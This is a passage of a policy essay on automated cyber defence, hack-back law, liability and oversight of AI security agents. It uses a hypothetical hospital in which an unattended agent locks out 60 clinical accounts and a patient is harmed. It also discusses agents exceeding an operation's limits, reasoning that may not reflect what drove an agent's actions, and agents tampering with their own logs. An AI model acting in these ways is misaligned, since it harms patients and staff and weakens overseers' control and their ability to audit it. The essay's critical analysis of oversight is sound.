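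Retaliation has happened at least once. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded them with junk traffic. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the hackers gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A private company could not deter attackers that way. However, the FBI had disrupted the right people, so the case doesn't show how a bystander would react. A hospital that lost a server to a stranger's mistake would probably call the police and its lawyers, whereas a foreign military might assume a hostile government was responsible.

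The idea that two automatic systems could fight each other has the least evidence to support it. Aspen Digital warns of a cycle in which each side believes it is defending itself, but gives no example. Trading programs have set off feedback loops within seconds by reacting to one another, so the mechanism is plausible. But in security, each side's software would have to recognise the other's strike as an attack, trace it to a source and have permission to strike that source.

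Even then, the exchange might die out. Suppose each response takes 30 seconds and nobody notices for 20 minutes. That is enough time for 40 strikes. If each strike is 10% stronger than the one before, the last is about 45 times as strong as the original attack, but if each is 10% weaker, the last has less than 2% of the original strength.

Software that only blocks traffic doesn't cause this kind of escalation. If two companies' filters wrongly block each other, the companies can't exchange data until someone lifts the blocks. That might be expensive, but the conflict can't go much further. The risk of escalation is therefore a much stronger objection to software that strikes other people's machines than to software that closes a clerk's account.

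### What US law allows

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, leaves private companies little room to strike back. Aspen Digital points out that it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and intentionally damaging one by knowingly sending code or commands. A good motive probably doesn't help, because the Supreme Court has held that the purpose of the access doesn't affect whether it was authorised.

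The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which came up for renewal in 2026, lets companies defend their own systems and, with written consent, those of others. It does not cover measures that substantially harm another party's systems.

With a court's permission, companies can also disable or seize systems that attackers use. In 2020, a court order allowed Microsoft to disable the internet addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a large network of infected computers. In September 2025, the company used another order to seize 338 websites belonging to a service that stole Microsoft 365 passwords. Getting an order is far slower than an automatic response, but a judge reviews the evidence before the company acts.

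Congress has twice declined to pass the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let companies hack back. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* says the concerns were attribution, foreign policy and immunity for the companies.

The idea returned in March 2026, when the US cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. Schneier (2026), in *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, called hacking back "an incredibly dumb idea", arguing that a counterattack makes sense in war but amounts to revenge in peacetime. Officials denied that the strategy meant hacking back. *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, quotes one as saying, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates."

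Five months later, the government did give companies a role in attacks. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme in which approved companies may break into, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies work under contract to the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require them to post a bond of at least $1 million.

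This is the closest recent government example of counter-action by private firms, but it isn't automatic retaliation. Programme directors from the two departments must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American or a computer in the United States must stop and report the mistake immediately.

The approval may cover less than it seems to, because one approved operation could include thousands of steps that software carries out alone. The memorandum encourages automation "wherever appropriate". *License to Hack?* (2026), from Crowell & Moring, the law firm where Raghavan and colleagues work, warns that AI agents could exceed an operation's limits faster than people can supervise them. A company that harms a bystander appears to have no protection from civil lawsuits.

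Another difficulty is that targets may have ties to foreign governments. CSIS says that the memorandum forbids attacks on groups associated with a state, but the memorandum's wording is narrower. It excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that sometimes works for a government could therefore be a legitimate target. The problem is especially serious in Russia, where it is hard to separate criminals from the state, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*. The presumption against state control lets operations start sooner but makes them more likely to hit a group whose government takes offence.

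The programme's directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write operating procedures. Four days after that deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and protection for the companies remained unresolved. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives at the largest firms will accept such poorly defined risks. Allies may also object. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) argues that private hacking back is unacceptable from France's point of view.

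### The Pentagon's exception

The US military has a separate policy on machines that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the Department of Defense's January 2023 text exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version had a similar exemption, which Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) interpreted as permitting less human control so that the military could respond quickly to computer threats.

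Under the exception, a system like MonsterMind would not break this directive by firing back on its own. Other laws and orders still apply to military hacking, so the exception does not itself authorise automatic strikes. The directive also doesn't govern private companies' products, so a seller can't cite the exception as official approval for removing people from the loop.

### Could fast defence calm a conflict?

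Supporters argue that rapid responses can prevent conflict. Attackers may stop trying if their attacks reliably fail, or if they fear punishment. Aspen Digital says attackers who expect a counterattack might decide the risks outweigh the reward. According to CSIS, faster and larger US operations against criminals would also send a signal to hostile states.

There is a good argument that automatic blocking reduces the risk of escalation. If software stops an attack before it does much damage, the victim has less reason to retaliate and more time to find out who was responsible. Blocking is also predictable, since an attacker can learn that a stolen account will close within a minute and that nothing else will happen.

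There is little evidence that attackers respond by giving up. Cloudflare stops floods within seconds, yet attackers still send millions of them. They might have sent more without the filters, but quick failure clearly doesn't deter everyone when another attempt costs almost nothing. Microsoft's court-ordered seizures show that a company can take away criminals' servers and websites, but not how many of those criminals then stopped.

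The disruption of Flax Typhoon provoked a counterattack, which supports the fear of escalation. But the hackers backed down when they learned who their opponent was, which suggests that the threat of punishment can work. An automatic strike from an unidentified source wouldn't carry that threat.

States may also have reasons for restraint. A *Policy Roundtable* for the *Texas National Security Review* discusses cyber conflict as an intelligence contest, in which governments often break into networks to steal secrets and usually prefer to avoid attention. This would make a war over one mistaken strike less likely, but ransomware gangs have different aims.

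Others expect more aggressive policies to make conflict worse. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026), written for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, warns that making offence the normal first response could fuel escalation and weaken trust. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that operations against criminals could lead the states that work with those criminals to intensify their attacks. The US programme is too new to test either prediction.

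Any calming effect of fast defence doesn't depend on striking back. A company can block an attack within seconds without knowing who sent it. Adding an automatic counterstrike would make the response less predictable, because neither side could be sure in advance whose machine it would hit.

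## Who answers for a decision no person made

A wrongful lockout can hurt people who never agreed to the software, even when it affects only the buyer's own systems. Suppose a hospital's IT team moves its logins to a new gateway one evening. At 2:40 a.m., the hospital's security agent detects 60 doctors and nurses signing in from one unfamiliar internet address, treats this as an attack, and disables their accounts. The wards can't open their medication records until 6:10, several patients get their medicines late, and one becomes seriously ill as a result. Nobody approved the lockout, but a security manager had switched on unattended mode in March.

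### Cause, explanation, liability and blame

Asking who is responsible for this combines four questions: who caused the harm, who can explain it to the patient's family, who is liable and who is to blame. People cause the harm if it would not have happened without something they did. They are liable if the law makes them pay or accept a penalty. Blame is the judgement that someone behaved badly, which colleagues or newspapers may make long before a court does. The technician who moved the gateway helped cause the lockout but deserves no blame if the hospital's procedures never mentioned the security agent.

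| | Part in causing the lockout | What they should be able to explain | Whom they might have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Let software lock clinical accounts alone | Why it accepted the risk, and how the wards were meant to cope | The patient |
| Seller | Built the agent and decided how much evidence it needs | Why the agent took the logins for an attack | The hospital, within the contract's limits; perhaps the patient |
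| Model's maker | Supplied the model that misread the logins | The model's known weaknesses and recent changes | Mainly the seller, under their own contract |
| Employee | Switched on unattended mode | What testing came first, and who agreed to it | Usually nobody, since employers generally answer for mistakes at work |

The hospital owes its patients safe care whatever software it buys, so it needs printed medication lists, emergency accounts and someone awake who can reverse a lockout. The seller owes the hospital accurate error rates and a reliable way to stop the agent. The model's maker may not know that the model is being used to guard a hospital, but it should warn the seller before an update that could change the agent's behaviour. If the manager switches on the mode after a trial and with the directors' consent, that is ordinary work, but doing it without asking which accounts the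 wards depend on would be careless.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. Operators have that control over an ordinary machine because its manual describes how it will behave. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the operator is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

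In the hospital example, neither the seller nor the manager could have predicted this particular lockout. Matthias considered having an expert check each of the machine's decisions, but objected that if experts were always available, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". A seller of unattended response could make a similar argument about night analysts. The objection goes too far, because a hospital might want software to sort thousands of alerts even if a person approved every lockout.

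The argument also requires too much foresight. The hospital couldn't have known that the agent would make this mistake on this night, but it could have known that some lockouts would be wrong, and it chose which accounts to expose to that risk. Matthias answers that a statistical error rate doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But people are often held responsible for taking risks without knowing whom they will hurt, as speeding drivers are. The hospital case arguably has too many responsible people, each of whom can blame the others.

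*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias was mostly concerned with culpability, meaning whether anyone deserves blame. The hospital might have no culpability gap, because everyone knows who switched on the mode, but still be unable to tell the family why the agent acted. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, which a hospital can assign to a named person on the day it buys the product.

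### The person who takes the blame

A company can also have the opposite problem, where someone who had little control gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the person takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct reading of a critical water level. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed, which newspapers reported as "human error".

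Elish found a similar pattern in US rules for autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a bad handover can only be the pilot's failure. An approval button can have the same effect in a SOC. If the seller's duty ends once an analyst clicks "approve", every wrongful lockout becomes the analyst's mistake, even if the analyst had ten seconds to decide and couldn't see the calendar of planned changes. Autonoma's licence comes close to this, though the company sells AI agents for software development rather than incident response. Customers "must review all Generated Outputs" before using them in production, and the company accepts no liability for operational failures.

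A serious objection to keeping a token human in the loop is that an overworked approver catches few errors and draws attention away from the decisions that matter, such as how much evidence the agent needs and how many people work at night.

Removing the approver doesn't fix this, because blame can fall on the nearest person left. At the hospital, that might be the manager who changed a setting months earlier, or the on-call technician who took three and a half hours to restore the accounts. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its software had failed to recognise her correctly and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had apparently been streaming a television programme and so was partly at fault, but Elish's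 point still holds because Uber had far more control over the car's design than the driver did.

Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, software faults caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish suggests that scapegoating is most likely straight after a well-publicised accident, so the hospital has good reason not to name a culprit on the first morning.

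Rules can also place responsibility on an organisation in advance. Knight Capital, rather than the technician who missed a server, paid the penalty under the market access rule. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers most sizeable hospitals. It requires senior management to approve and oversee security measures, and allows countries to hold managers liable for failures.

### What the contracts promise

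Sellers' contracts leave most of the risk of a wrongful lockout with the buyer. CrowdStrike's standard terms, which apply unless a customer negotiates others, cap either side's liability at the total fees for the product over the subscription and exclude lost revenue and lost data. If the hospital paid a hypothetical $60,000 a year for three years, the cap would be $180,000. If the lockout cost it $2 million, it would bear at least $1.82 million, and more if part of the loss was of an excluded kind.

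CrowdStrike promises that its product will operate without "Error", but it defines an error as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as the documentation describes. An agent's wrong judgement about 60 logins might not qualify. If it did, the customer could get a correction or a refund for the unused part of the subscription, but nothing for the disruption.

The terms also exclude use in "direct or indirect life-support systems" and anywhere that "failure could result in death, severe physical injury, or property damage". Read literally, this could rule out much of a hospital, and it gives CrowdStrike a defence when the harm is worst. The customer must also answer for everything done through its user accounts, so the seller treats the manager's choice in March as the hospital's.

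CrowdStrike's warranty for Falcon Complete, its managed service, offers more, but for a different kind of failure. CrowdStrike (2021) agreed to cover certain expenses of a security incident up to a cap, and otherwise provided the service "as is". Such a warranty pays when an attacker gets through but not when the service wrongly locks out a hospital's night shift, so it gives the seller a financial reason to prefer wrongful lockouts to missed attacks. A hospital could ask for a similar warranty covering wrongful actions by the service.

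BT, the British telecoms company, sells a managed service built on CrowdStrike's software. Under a 2024 version of its terms, one package lets BT's analyst centre quarantine a compromised device automatically. The customer signs a policy listing the devices BT may act on, and BT "shall not be responsible for any impact" on devices. The customer must then repair the device and tell BT before BT releases it, which is awkward if nothing was wrong with the device. The signed list is useful because it records who accepted the risk.

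Some buyers negotiate additional protection. A UK public-sector contract for CrowdStrike products, listed on the government's procurement site Contracts Finder, requires the supplier to carry professional indemnity insurance of at least £1 million per claim. Insurance helps ensure that a supplier can pay what it owes, but it doesn't increase the supplier's liability.

It is reasonable for sellers to cap their liability, because one faulty rule can harm thousands of customers at once, and unlimited liability would force sellers to charge far more or risk bankruptcy. But a seller that advertises the lack of human approval could accept a higher cap for wrongful automatic actions alone, which would be better evidence of its confidence than the advertising.

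### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing how far a customer can get past such limits. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, after the July outage led it to cancel about 7,000 flights. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta complained that CrowdStrike sent the update without a staged rollout and without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated IT systems and refusal of help.

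On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gross negligence is a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake, and Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse it. Delta can also argue that CrowdStrike entered Delta's computers without authority. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement authorised its updates, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation.

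The judge narrowed the fraud claim by excluding alleged misrepresentations from before the companies' agreement of 30 June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability and Georgia consumer law. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* therefore treats the ruling as largely a defeat for Delta, while Reuters emphasises how much survived. The ruling appears to be the latest major one in the case, which it sent towards discovery and trial without deciding whether CrowdStrike is liable.

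Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and head of a security company, told Security Management that even if Delta wins, it could be a "nominal victory" that brings little money, because most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages. Our hospital would have a weaker case than Delta on consent, because its own manager switched on the feature that caused the harm. Its case might be stronger if the seller had hidden a known fault.

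Delta also had to answer to its passengers. The US transport department classed the cancellations as "controllable", meaning the airline was responsible for them, according to the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. The government has since closed its investigation of the airline, iTnews reports in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The hospital's patients would likewise turn to the hospital first, whoever made the software.

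### Whether insurance would pay

Cyber insurance can cover an outage that no attacker caused. United Airlines says that seven insurers paid their shares of its losses from the CrowdStrike outage but that Homesite refused to pay $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite responds that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

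A hospital shouldn't assume that its own insurance policy would work the same way. Some policies distinguish a security breach from a system failure, and a wrong decision by a security product that is working as configured may not clearly count as either. Many also pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, so a lockout from 2:40 to 6:10 might end before the cover begins. The hospital should describe the unattended mode to its insurer and get a written answer about coverage before switching it on.

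### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Having someone monitor the system and intervene when needed could therefore satisfy Article 14, if that person had enough time and authority to do so.

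Most security products probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. That category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies. Under Recital 55, however, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding, and this one doesn't exempt security software from the whole Act. A product could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if its maker also intends it to evaluate employees' behaviour.

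The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review describes the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, and it must normally offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The restriction probably applies when software suspends a nurse for suspected theft, with loss of pay, but probably not when it locks a nurse out for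 three hours.

European regulators' guidance on Article 22 says a token human reviewer doesn't change this. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If an analyst approved every suspension without reading it, the hospital's decisions would still legally be solely automated.

The patient may soon also be able to claim under a new EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, and the maker can't use its contract with the hospital to avoid liability. The maker of a defective component, which could include the AI model, may be liable too. The directive wouldn't compensate the hospital for its own lost income, so the contract's cap would still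 apply to that loss.

### What governments advise

Official advice on AI agents is stricter than most of these laws. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that a human approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, that people rather than the agent decide which actions need approval, and that the organisation assign responsibility for errors before they happen.

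More specific guidance on using AI in security, dated 27 May, limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", but also recommends approval for any "high impact or state-changing" action (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Disabling one clerk's account fits the first description and arguably the second, since it changes the state of the account. The sensible reading is that a company may approve such a lockout in advance if it can quickly undo it. This would not cover locking 60 clinical accounts at once, which is broad and high-impact.

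The same guidance leaves accountability with "the human cyber defender". That is fair if the defender controls the agent's limits and can refuse to use it. Otherwise the defender is Elish's crumple zone, blamed for decisions they had little control over. The agency's suggested questions for sellers are more helpful because they include who is accountable when the AI makes an error and how the seller investigates it.

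After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on 24 July. It called for approval points for higher-risk activities and said that people should be able to audit and reverse actions. It also said that agents could greatly strengthen defenders. The agencies' advice isn't binding on most companies, but a court deciding whether the hospital was careless might well ask why the hospital ignored it.

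### Exaggerated claims

A seller can also be liable for its advertising. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners, of falsely claiming that the scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless belongings. At one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After staff raised the scanner's sensitivity, half of its alarms were reportedly false. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it included no fine.

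The FTC's objections to Evolv's scanners, which look for knives and guns, would apply equally to a security agent that misses intruders and locks out nurses. Precise claims are easier to test. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when testing put it at 53% on general text. A claim like "No human in the loop required" would be harder to disprove, unless the seller's own staff were quietly checking the agent's decisions.

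### What a log must contain

Sellers have a good reply to the charge that nobody can explain a machine's decision. An analyst who approved the hospital's lockout at 2:41 might remember little by the morning and have written down only "suspicious logins". Software can record everything it looked at. For the hospital's case, a useful log would contain:

- the evidence as it stood at 2:40, because the underlying records may change;
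- the version of the model, its instructions and settings, and who last changed them;
- the rule that allowed the agent to act alone;
- every search and command, with its result and exact time;
- the accounts affected, and any warning the agent sent to staff;
- who reversed the lockout, when, and why.

Unlike an approval click, these records would show the hospital whether the agent could access the calendar of planned changes and had looked at it. The fault lies mainly in the hospital's installation if nobody had connected the calendar, but the seller bears more responsibility if the agent had access and never looked.

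The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents produce long, repetitive logs from which people struggle to extract anything useful. It also warns that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so rerunning the agent can't replace a record of what it did the first time. The agent's written reasoning doesn't prove why it acted, because a model can give a plausible reason that didn't drive its choice. Its searches and commands are firmer evidence. In an Australian government standard, the Digital Transformation Agency asks for "auditable reasoning logs" to support human review. These logs are worthwhile as long as reviewers compare the stated reasons with the actions.

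The agent must not be able to alter its own log, because an intruder who took control of the agent could then erase the evidence. The five countries' agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. The hospital should also keep its own copy, since it may later face the seller in court. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an injured patient may take years to bring a claim.
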